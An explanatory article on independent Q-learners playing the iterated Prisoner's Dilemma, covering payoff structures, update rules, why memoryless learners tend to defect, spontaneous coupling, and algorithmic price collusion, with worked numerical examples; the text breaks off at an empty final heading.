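# Independent Q-learning in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with simultaneous and alternating moves

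## What is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and what is an independent Q-learner?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it and described the payoffs as prison sentences. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

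Some programs that researchers use to play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma start without knowing the payoffs and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they collect. Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, is a common choice for these learners. An independent Q-learner uses only its own rewards and has no model of how the other player learns. Two independent Q-learners often end up defecting on each other, but not always. The exceptions particularly interest economists, because two sellers whose pricing software learns to cooperate will keep prices high.

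### The payoffs

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor offense. Silence counts as cooperation (with the other robber, not with the prosecutor) and confession as defection.

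Game theorists replace the prison sentences with four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the same table applies to the other player.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
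|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it dominates in a single round. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

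A further condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game is repeated. It means that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs here, 6 > 5, so each player averages 3 a round by cooperating and 2.5 by taking turns. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, include both conditions in their definition of the game. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, require only the ordering of the payoffs.

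If both players know which round is the last, they defect in every round. Nothing they do in the last round can affect later play, so both defect in it. Since their choices in the round before can't change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument doesn't apply if there is no known last round.

In an endless game, theorists discount future payoffs. A payoff one round away counts γ times as much as a payoff now, a payoff two rounds away counts γ² times as much, and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. (γ can also be read as the chance that another round follows.) Suppose γ = 0.9 and the other player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting now brings 5 and then at best 1 a round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so defection no longer dominates.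 With γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the player does better by defecting.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because the best response to a player who always defects is to defect as well. However, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) cites the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, to show that the Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria when it is repeated forever.

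The donation game is a special case that makes much of the arithmetic easier. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c, and defecting does nothing. Taking b = 3 and c = 1 gives T = b = 3, R = b − c = 2, P = 0 and S = −c = −1. These payoffs satisfy both the ordering (3 > 2 > 0 > −1) and the condition on taking turns (4 > 2). They also satisfy T + S = R + P = b − c = 2, which means that a player gains exactly c by defecting, whatever the other player does. This equality fails in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where T + S is 5 and R + P is 4, and defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. It holds for the payoffs in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which are 0, −1, −2 and −3, because they are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, less 2 in every cell. The donation game also makes sense when the players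 take turns to move, because each act of cooperation has its own payoffs, −c for the actor and b for the other player.

### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The learner keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for every action in every state it can distinguish. Each Q-value estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every round the learner corrects one entry:

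Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it arrived in. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, so max Q(s′, a′) is the learner's current estimate of how well it can do from s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the learner adds to the old estimate.

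Suppose a learner remembers the last round and uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated, so the state is CC (own move first). The learner now defects while the other player cooperates, which gives the learner a reward of 5 and leads to state DC. If the learner's table holds 20 for defecting in CC and 12 for the better action in DC, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8. This is 4.2 below the old estimate, so the entry for defecting in CC falls by a tenth of that, from 20 to 19.58. All other entries stay the same. The estimate falls even though the learner received the largest payoff in the game, because the table holds a low value for the state that followed.

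Papers scale Q-values differently. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply each reward by 1 − γ before the update (they write δ for γ), which keeps all values between S and T. Endless mutual cooperation then has a value of 3, compared with 30 under the plain update when γ = 0.9.

The learner also uses the table to choose its actions. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it could miss a better one that it had not tried enough. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the learner takes its highest-rated action most of the time and explores at a rate ε. Papers define ε differently. In Meylahn and Schäfer, and in Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), ε is the chance that the learner picks at random, and half of those random picks land on the action it already preferred. In Bertrand, Duque and colleagues' *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably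 Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), ε is the chance of taking the other action. So ε = 0.1 means that the learner departs from its preferred action on average once in twenty rounds under the first definition and once in ten under the second. If two learners explore independently and each departs once in twenty rounds, nearly a tenth of all rounds contain at least one departure.

### What the learner remembers

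The simplest Q-learner is stateless. It has two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and no record of earlier moves. It therefore cannot represent a rule such as "cooperate if the other cooperated", or learn to retaliate. The discount factor is also of little use to it. Banchio and Mantegazza keep the term γ max Q in the stateless update, but with only one state that term is the same whichever action the learner has just taken, so only the immediate rewards distinguish the two actions. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) omits the term.

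A learner with a memory of one round uses the two players' last moves as its state. That gives four states (CC, CD, DC and DD), eight Q-values, and 16 possible rules for choosing a move when not exploring. Each additional round of memory quadruples the size of the Q-table. There is also a theoretical reason to stop at one round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* cites a proof by William Press and Freeman Dyson that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the game to be played as if both players remembered only the last round.

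A memory-one strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four combinations of the two players' last moves. Several of these strategies have names. In the table, the player's own last move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit for Tat | C | D | C | D |
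| Generous Tit for Tat | C | C with a fixed chance, otherwise D | C | C with the same chance, otherwise D |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (Pavlov) | C | D | D | C |
| Firm but Fair (Forgiver) | C | D | C | C |

Always Defect and the two forms of Tit for Tat are reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move. The other three also depend on the player's own last move. Grim cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection by either side ends cooperation for good unless both players later cooperate by accident in the same round. A Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player repeats its move after R or T, which count as wins, and switches after P or S, which count as losses. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. Firm but Fair differs from Win-Stay, Lose-Shift only in that the player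 goes back to cooperating after exploiting a cooperator.

The table does not specify the first move. Tit for Tat conventionally starts by cooperating, while Meylahn and Schäfer draw their learners' first state at random. They also list the four entries in the opposite order, from DD to CC, so Grim appears as DDDC.

### Separate tables and shared ones

The term "independent learner" comes from Claus and Boutilier, who used it for agents that update the values of their own actions without regard to what anyone else did. They contrasted it with a joint-action learner, which keeps a value for each pair of actions and estimates how often the other agent plays each action. A memory-one Q-learner fits this definition imperfectly because it sees the other player's last move as part of the state. It still counts as independent here because nothing in its table represents the other player as something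 that learns.

Two independent learners have separate tables, which can come to differ by chance alone. One may learn to play Grim while the other learns Always Defect, and with 16 rules each, there are 256 possible pairs. In self-play, as Bertrand and colleagues define it, both players act from a single table, each reading the last round from its own side, so only 16 pairs are possible. If the players also start from a round in which they made the same move, and neither explores, they make the same move as each other in every later round and never receive T or S. This makes self-play far easier to analyse, but it also prevents one learner from exploiting the other for long. A proof about self-play therefore does not carry over to independent learners without further argument. Some authors use "self-play" more loosely, for two copies of one algorithm with separate tables, which are independent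 learners.

### A guarantee that assumes a stationary environment

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single learner's Q-values converge, with probability 1, to those of the best possible policy if four conditions hold. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, rewards must be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The environment must also be stationary, meaning that the average reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and action, and do not change over time.

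For a memory-one learner, an opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy is just another source of chance in the environment, so Q-learning will find the best response to it.

An opponent who is also learning violates the assumption that the environment stays fixed. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p. At p = 0.9 these are 2.7 and 4.6; if the opponent's learning brings p down to 0.1, they are 0.3 and 1.4. The learner's Q-values average over rewards from both periods, and the value of an action it has not tried lately still reflects how the opponent used to play. Claus and Boutilier concluded that convergence is not guaranteed, although the independent learners in their experiments did converge. Those learners always received identical rewards, whereas players of a Prisoner's Dilemma can receive different ones. The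 survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly concludes that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings but often perform acceptably anyway.

One way around the problem is to have the players take turns learning. Usui and Ueda hold one player's strategy fixed while the other learns its best reply, then swap the roles, so the learner's environment is stationary during each stage. This method can show which pairs of strategies learning could settle on, but not which of those pairs two learners will reach when both update after every round.

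Simulations often break another of the theorem's conditions by keeping the learning rate α constant. The squares of a constant learning rate add up without limit, so the estimates keep fluctuating even against a fixed opponent. Meylahn and Schäfer deliberately keep both α and ε constant, arguing that software in a changing market has to keep adapting. Their learners never settle permanently on one pair of strategies, and Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time spent in each pair.

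## Why do learners without memory end up defecting?

Suppose a stateless learner's partner cooperates with probability x, whatever the learner does. Cooperating then earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and defecting earns xT + (1 − x)P, so defecting is better by

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

If the partner cooperates with probability x, defection's average payoff exceeds cooperation's by x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S). In any Prisoner's Dilemma T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so this difference is positive for every x from 0 to 1. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it is 1 + x. A more cooperative partner raises the average payoff of both actions, but defection's remains larger, so a learner with accurate estimates rates defection higher.

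### Why patience does not help

A high discount factor does nothing for a stateless learner's ranking of the two actions, because the update adds the same discounted future after either one. If M is the larger of the two Q-values, the estimates settle at

Q(C) = xR + (1 − x)S + γM

Q(D) = xT + (1 − x)P + γM

and γM cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, work out the case of a partner who always defects when γ = 0.8. The Q-values settle at 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. With γ = 0 they would be 0 and 1, which is the same gap.

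A partner that is also learning may well respond to defection by defecting more, which lowers the learner's payoff. But this loss comes many rounds later, and the update attributes it to whatever action the learner is taking by then, not to the defections that caused it.

Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, gave a more general argument for defection. If both learners stop changing, each faces a stationary partner and should have learned its best reply. Players without memory cannot punish a defection, so the only pair of best replies is mutual defection in every round. The argument is weak because it assumes that the learners settle in this way. Waltman and Kaymak also proved that some memoryless learners cooperate under certain payoffs and learning rates.

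### How cooperation breaks down

Suppose two stateless learners, A and B, play with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 0. Both start with Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 1, so both cooperate, and their estimate for cooperating is correct. Because A explores, it occasionally defects at random. B is cooperating, so each defection gives A 5 and moves its Q(D) a tenth of the way towards 5. The table shows this rise in Q(D) and the fall in Q(C) when a learner cooperates with a defector and receives 0.

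| Number of updates | Q(D), when each defection pays 5 | Q(C), when each cooperation pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 2.87 | 1.59 |
| 7 | 3.09 | 1.43 |
| 10 | | 1.05 |
| 11 | | 0.94 |

The seventh defection raises A's Q(D) above 3, and from then on A defects even when it isn't acting at random. If A defects at random once in twenty rounds, seven defections take about 140 rounds. Cooperating in between does not slow this down, because Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken, so Q(D) stays the same until A next defects.

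B is still cooperating and now receives 0 every round. After eleven such rounds, counting A's seventh experiment as the first, B's Q(C) has fallen to 0.94. That is below B's Q(D) of 1, so B starts to defect too.

A's Q(D) has risen to about 4.3, but mutual defection gives a reward of only 1, so the estimate is below 3 after five rounds. A's Q(C) is still 3 because A has not cooperated since the breakdown, so A cooperates again and receives 0. A then switches between the two actions while both estimates fall. A's Q(C) drops from 3 to below 1 after A has cooperated eleven times, by choice or at random, while B defects. If neither learner experiments again, this stage lasts just over 50 rounds.

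Both learners now prefer to defect, and Q(D) cannot fall below 1 because a defector never earns less than that. To escape mutual defection, they need to cooperate by chance in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds if each cooperates at random once in twenty. A learner that cooperates alone earns 0, which lowers its Q(C) further. After two more such rounds, Q(C) is 0.76, and one round of mutual cooperation would raise it only to 0.99. From Q(C) = 0, a learner would need four rounds of mutual cooperation, with no failure in between, to bring Q(C) above 1. *Learned Collusion* (2023) calls this a defection trap, in which a learner that occasionally tries cooperating with a partner that mostly defects only finds again that defecting is better.

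Exploration therefore pushes learners toward defection whether they are both cooperating or both defecting. A learner that tries defecting during mutual cooperation earns 5 instead of 3, which makes defection look better, and a learner that tries cooperating during mutual defection earns 0 instead of 1, which makes cooperation look worse.

Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, derived a formula for the number of exploratory defections that end a spell of cooperation. For γ = 0 it gives the smallest whole number above

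ln[(T − R) / (T − P)] / ln(1 − α)

With the payoffs and learning rate used here, this expression equals 6.6, which rounds up to seven defections. Their full formula also includes the discount factor γ, and setting γ = 0.9 would raise the number to 23. A high discount factor can therefore delay the breakdown, but it does not change which action the learner ends up preferring.

Moriyama and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of stateless learners over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.25 and a mutual-cooperation payoff of 4.1 instead of 3. The formula predicts six defections for these settings. In one run it took exactly six, but the average was four, mainly because Q(D) had often not fallen back to 1 before cooperation resumed. They had chosen a payoff just high enough for one accidental round of mutual cooperation to start a longer spell, but both learners still defected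 in 83% of all rounds.

### The moving-target problem

A's seven experiments correctly measured the payoff for defecting on B, which was 5 at the time. Once A acted on that estimate, B changed its behaviour, which reduced the payoff for defecting to 1 and the payoff for cooperating from 3 to 0. This moving-target problem arises when two learners are paired because each correction to one learner's estimates can change its behaviour, and therefore the values the other learner is trying to estimate.

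Q-learning makes the problem worse by updating only the value of the action taken. While A was defecting, it compared a Q(D) that closely tracked B's current behaviour with a Q(C) of 3 that was still based on B's behaviour before the breakdown.

The learners in the example end up defecting because defection pays more at every value of x, so each time a learner brings its estimates up to date, they favour defection. Moving targets alone do not favour defection, because a learner with outdated estimates can just as easily go on cooperating for too long, as A did when it returned to cooperation eleven times.

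### Sandholm and Crites's experiments

In early experiments, reported in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired Q-learners first with Tit for Tat, a fixed strategy, and then with each other. The research project's final report, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), describes the set-up in detail.

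The payoffs were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which are the usual values divided by ten. Most of the learners could see earlier moves. Some kept their Q-values in a table and remembered the last one, two or three rounds. Others used a recurrent neural network, which can in principle carry information from any earlier round. Each game lasted 300,000 rounds, and Sandholm and Crites averaged the results of the last 100 rounds over 100 games for each pairing. They set γ to 0.95 to encourage cooperation.

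The learners explored by the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann exploration. The further an action's Q-value lies below the other's, the less often the learner chooses it. How much the difference matters depends on a parameter called the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is almost random, and at a low one the learner nearly always takes the action with the higher Q-value. Sandholm and Crites started the temperature at 5, multiplied it by 0.999 after every round and ended exploration once it fell below 0.01. That happens after about 6,200 rounds, so the learners did not explore for most of the game.

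Q-learning worked very well against Tit for Tat. Learners with a table and a memory of one round learned to cooperate within thousands of rounds, while those with networks needed tens of thousands. Sandholm and Crites also varied the discount factor γ for the table learners, because the best reply to Tit for Tat depends on it. With these payoffs, a player should always defect if γ is below 1/4, alternate between defecting and cooperating if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate if it is higher. The learners defected at settings up to 0.2, alternated from 0.25 to 0.65 and cooperated from 0.7 upwards, in all 100 games at every setting. Patience did matter for these learners, which could see the last round and faced an opponent that answered each defection in the next one.

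When two Q-learners played each other, clear cooperation was rare, even with γ at 0.95. Pairs in which both players used tables cooperated most. Pairs with at least one network player cooperated much less, possibly because networks need more examples and the exploration phase was too short for them. Neither player ever exploited the other completely, but some pairs settled into unequal cycles, such as alternating between mutual cooperation and a one-sided defection.

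Players tended to cooperate more when the temperature cooled more slowly. Players with longer memories did slightly better than partners with shorter ones, but there was more cooperation overall when both remembered only one round. If neither player explored, the random starting Q-values determined the outcome, and the players often cooperated. If only one explored, the other risked being exploited.

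Sandholm and Crites also tested learners with no memory at all. Waltman and Kaymak report that these always learned to defect.

Q-learners can learn to cooperate with Tit for Tat, so the algorithm alone does not explain why two learners with memory so often failed to cooperate. But Tit for Tat differs from a second learner in two ways, since it is fixed and it rewards cooperation. A fixed partner is not enough, because a Q-learner paired with Always Defect would learn to defect. Sandholm and Crites gave both explanations for the failures, that the other learner kept changing and that it did not start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. The pairing matters less for learners without memory. Defection is their better action against any partner whose chance of cooperating does not depend on their moves, whether or not that partner is learning.

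### Softmax exploration and the replicator equation

With two actions, a softmax learner cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(Q(D) − Q(C)) / τ])

where τ is the temperature. (Many papers write T, which here stands for the temptation payoff.) Suppose Q(D) is 1 higher than Q(C). The learner then cooperates in about 48% of rounds if τ = 10, in 27% if τ = 1 and almost never if τ = 0.1. An ε-greedy learner, by contrast, explores equally often whether the gap is large or tiny.

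Because the probability changes smoothly with the Q-values, theorists can describe softmax learning with differential equations. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, took the limit of very small learning steps. If the learner cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, their equation for the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes, with time suitably rescaled,

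dx/dt = x(1 − x) { −[y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S)] − τ ln[x / (1 − x)] }

The square bracket after the first minus sign is the advantage of defecting, derived at the start, and it always pushes x down. Without the last term, the equation is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common if it earns more than the average. The last term comes from exploration and pulls x towards one half. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) compares the two parts to selection and mutation.

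The learners settle where the two forces balance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a temperature of τ = 1, each cooperates in about 23% of rounds. This falls to about 3% at τ = 0.3 and approaches zero as τ does. The remaining cooperation comes from exploration, since both learners still rate defection higher. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that for any temperature above zero, the solutions of their equations never cycle and always converge to a resting point.

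Ordinary Q-learning does not quite follow these equations. The derivation treats both Q-values as if they were updated equally often, but the learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken. Kianercy and Galstyan acknowledged that rarely played actions could cause problems and mentioned a remedy, which is to make updates larger for actions the learner takes less often. Goll and colleagues instead modelled the unmodified algorithm. Their model has the same resting point, with 23% cooperation at τ = 1. Changing γ does not move this point, but it does affect whether the learners reach it. With a learning rate of 0.01, they spiral in towards the point if γ is below about 0.75. Above that, even a tiny difference between the two learners grows until they circle the point indefinitely.

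The cause is again that each learner's target moves as its partner learns. In the example with γ = 0.8, one learner defects almost all the time, so its Q(D) is up to date and its Q(C) lags far behind. When Q(C) catches up, this learner starts to cooperate more, which makes both actions more profitable for its partner. The partner defects more often than it cooperates, so its Q(D) rises first and it cooperates much less. Then the roles reverse. A high discount factor makes the swings larger, because a lasting change of 1 in the payoff per round moves the settled Q-value by 1 / (1 − γ), or 5 when γ = 0.8.

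These swings can take a very long time to appear. In one run with γ = 0.8, the learners started by cooperating with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 and soon seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million rounds before breaking down.

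## Why do learners without memory sometimes cooperate after all?

A stateless learner with accurate estimates of both actions' values would always defect. But a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it takes, so the other estimate lags and the two are rarely accurate at once. In some games this lag keeps two stateless learners cooperating most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza explained how this happens and called it spontaneous coupling.

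### The investment game

In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, each player starts with two dollars and either cooperates by investing them in a shared pool or defects by keeping them. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, regardless of who invested.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 2g | S = g |
| **Defect** | T = 2 + g | P = 2 |

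A player gets 2 − g more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, since T − R and P − S both equal 2 − g. Cooperating adds g to the other player's payoff. The game is therefore a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, with 2 added to every payoff. As g rises, a cooperator gives up less and the other player gains more, so the ratio c/b falls from 2/3 at g = 1.2 to 1/9 at g = 1.8.

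### How the learners return to cooperation

Suppose g = 1.8 (so T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8), the learning rate is 0.1 and γ = 0. Learners A and B have cooperated for a long time, so both have a Q(C) of 3.6. Both have also occasionally defected at random and earned 3.8 each time, which has raised their Q(D) close to Q(C). A now defects at random again.

| | A's Q(C) | A's Q(D) | B's Q(C) | B's Q(D) |
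|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| After A defects alone | 3.60 | 3.61 | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| After both defect | 3.60 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.35 |

A's defection raises its Q(D) just above its Q(C). B earns 1.8 instead of 3.6 in that round, so B's Q(C) drops below its Q(D). Both learners therefore defect in the next round and earn 2, which is far below their Q(D) values, so those values fall sharply. Their Q(C) values don't change because neither learner cooperated. Q(C) is now higher than Q(D) again for both learners, so they return to cooperation at the same time.

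A's Q(C) is still 3.60, which is what cooperation earns against a cooperator. It has not fallen toward the 1.8 that cooperation earns against a defector, because B returned to cooperation in the same round. A needs six more random defections to push Q(D) above 3.6 again, which takes about 120 rounds at one every twenty rounds. A random defection by B can make A switch to defection sooner.

The breakdown in the previous section ended differently because B had not experimented and its Q(D) was still 1. B therefore kept cooperating until its Q(C) had fallen to 1 as well. Coupling works only if the second learner follows the first quickly, while its own Q(C) is still high.

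### Simulations and a limit on exploration

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of ε-greedy learners with α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. They started all Q-values above the value of endless mutual cooperation. They report 100 runs for each value of g in the text, but 1,000 in the chart caption. They counted a run as ending in defection if both players defected in more than half of the rounds, which happened only at low values of g. At high values, the learners cooperated most of the time, with short spells of mutual defection at irregular intervals.

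To explain the role of g, they took the limit of very small learning steps and assumed that both learners start with the same Q-values. A cooperative resting point then exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g) / g)

The fraction under the root is c/b. At the resting point, Q(C) and Q(D) are equal, and the learners divide their time between the two actions. The table gives values calculated from Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas. The last column leaves out random moves.

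| g | b | c | Exploration rate at which cooperation disappears | Time spent preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | none |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

For g = 1.1 the exact limit is 0.095, just below the 0.1 in the simulations. More exploration hinders cooperation because the learner more often tries the action it doesn't prefer, which keeps its estimate of that action more up to date.

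Even below the limit, the learners may end up defecting, because mutual defection is always a second resting point and the starting Q-values determine which one they reach.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, object that coupling relies on the assumption of identical learners. The proof does rely on it. Without equal starting values the equations become chaotic, and Banchio and Mantegazza could only argue from simulations that the learners stay around a similar point. But cooperation appeared in the simulations even though random exploration soon makes the two learners differ, and the formula for the time spent cooperating fitted the simulations closely.

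### Neither retaliation nor equilibrium

Learners without memory cannot punish a defection. In the example, B began to defect because one low payoff had pulled its Q(C) below its Q(D), and it would have done so whatever the cause of that payoff. The moves alone still look like punishment followed by forgiveness, with long cooperation, then a defection, then a short spell in which both defect. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that an observer could not distinguish the outcome from that of a market in which sellers monitor each other imperfectly and punish price cuts.

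Cooperation is also not an equilibrium of the one-round game. In every round of mutual cooperation at g = 1.8, either player could earn 0.2 more by defecting. If B always cooperated, A's random defections would eventually raise its Q(D) above its Q(C), and A would defect from then on. For the same reason, coupled learners never cooperate all the time. They are always learning the best reply to the partner's current behaviour, and cooperation persists only because that behaviour changes before they finish learning.

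### Updating both values at the same speed

At ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers cooperation updates Q(C) in 95% of rounds and Q(D) in 5%. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that cooperation disappears if the learner updates both values at the same speed. Such a learner learns its dominant action in any game with a dominant-strategy equilibrium, whatever algorithms the other players use, as long as all players keep exploring.

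The donation game shows why. Suppose that after every round the learner works out what its other action would have earned against the partner's actual move, and updates both values. Defecting would always have earned c more than cooperating, so the gap G = Q(D) − Q(C) changes according to

G ← (1 − α)G + αc

The equation no longer contains the partner's moves or γ, so the gap approaches c from any starting point. In the example above, the round of mutual defection would also have lowered A's Q(C) from 3.60 to 3.42, below A's Q(D) of 3.45, so A would have kept defecting.

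Economists had already seen this difference in simulated markets. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that pricing algorithms kept prices high if they updated only their estimate of what the price they had charged would earn, and competed prices down if they updated their estimates for every price. Banchio and Mantegazza reproduced the result with two sellers and two prices, 0.5 and 2. If both charge 2 each earns 1, if both charge 0.5 each earns 0.625, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing. Sellers who update their estimates for both prices always settle on the low one, while those who update only the estimate for the price they charged can stay at the high one. To update both, a seller needs to know the demand for its product so that it can work out what the other price would have earned.

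The remedy from the previous section, larger updates for rarely taken actions, evens out the speeds without that knowledge. Goll and colleagues describe another method, which keeps the policy fixed for a batch of rounds and then updates each value with the average result. It needs batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds to behave much as the softmax equations predict.

### Falling into defection and getting out again

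Coupling can keep two learners cooperating, but it does little to help a pair that already defects and has low values of Q(C). Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, an earlier version of *Learned Collusion*, measured how often such pairs escape this defection trap. The payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5. Both learners started just inside the trap, with Q(C) at 0.95 and Q(D) at 1 (on a scale where endless mutual defection has a value of 1). For each setting, the table shows how many of 90 simulated pairs left the trap at least once in 10,000 rounds.

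| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.1** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **α = 0.3** | 6% | 20% | 86% |
| **α = 0.5** | 27% | 92% | 100% |

The joint accident needed for an escape is more likely when learners explore often, and each accident changes the estimates more when the learning rate is high. But the same settings make cooperation break down sooner. At α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, every pair escaped, yet the learners cooperated jointly only about 7% of the time. The best setting Compte tried, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.075, raised joint cooperation to 18%.

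Compte also found that learners do not always return to cooperation as neatly as A and B did. While their estimates lie between P and R, a round in which both make the same move shifts both tables towards cooperation, and a round in which only one defects shifts both towards defection. The estimates change by different amounts, so one learner usually switches before the other. This leads to a disorganised phase of one-sided and mutual defections, which tends to bring each learner's two estimates close together and so gives both a chance to switch to cooperation at once. But the estimates also fall during this phase, and if it lasts too long they drop below P and the pair is stuck in mutual defection again.

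A small bias towards cooperation makes traps less of a problem. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, two unbiased learners each got an average payoff of 1.16 a round. When one of them added 0.04 to its Q(C) while choosing moves, its average rose to 1.45 and its unbiased partner's rose to 1.56.

How much must one accidental round of mutual cooperation achieve? Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014), in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, answered this with a condition on the payoffs. Suppose γ = 0 and long mutual defection has brought Q(D) to P, while lone attempts at cooperation have brought Q(C) to S. One round of mutual cooperation then moves Q(C) to (1 − α)S + αR. The learner prefers cooperation afterwards if

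αR + (1 − α)S > P

The condition is the same for any γ. With P = 1, S = 0 and α = 0.25, R must be above 4. With the same P and S and the usual R of 3, α must be above 1/3. In a donation game the condition becomes α > c/b. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations use α = 0.05, so a single accident would be enough there only if g were above 1.9.

The temptation payoff matters if the learner has recently exploited its partner, because Q(D) is then still well above P. Moriyama and colleagues tested this with T = 100, P = 1, S = 0, α = 0.25, γ = 0 and ε = 0.1, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds for each value of R. They left out the first 100 rounds of each run.

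| R | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 90 | 68% |
| 99 | 73% |

All four games satisfy the simple condition. But if Q(D) has reached 100, fifteen rounds of mutual defection must pass at R = 10 before one accident is enough, compared with five at R = 99. If either learner cooperates alone in the meantime, its Q(C) falls again. Even the 1% at R = 10 is more than the 0.25% that random moves alone would produce.

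### Small learning steps or rare exploration

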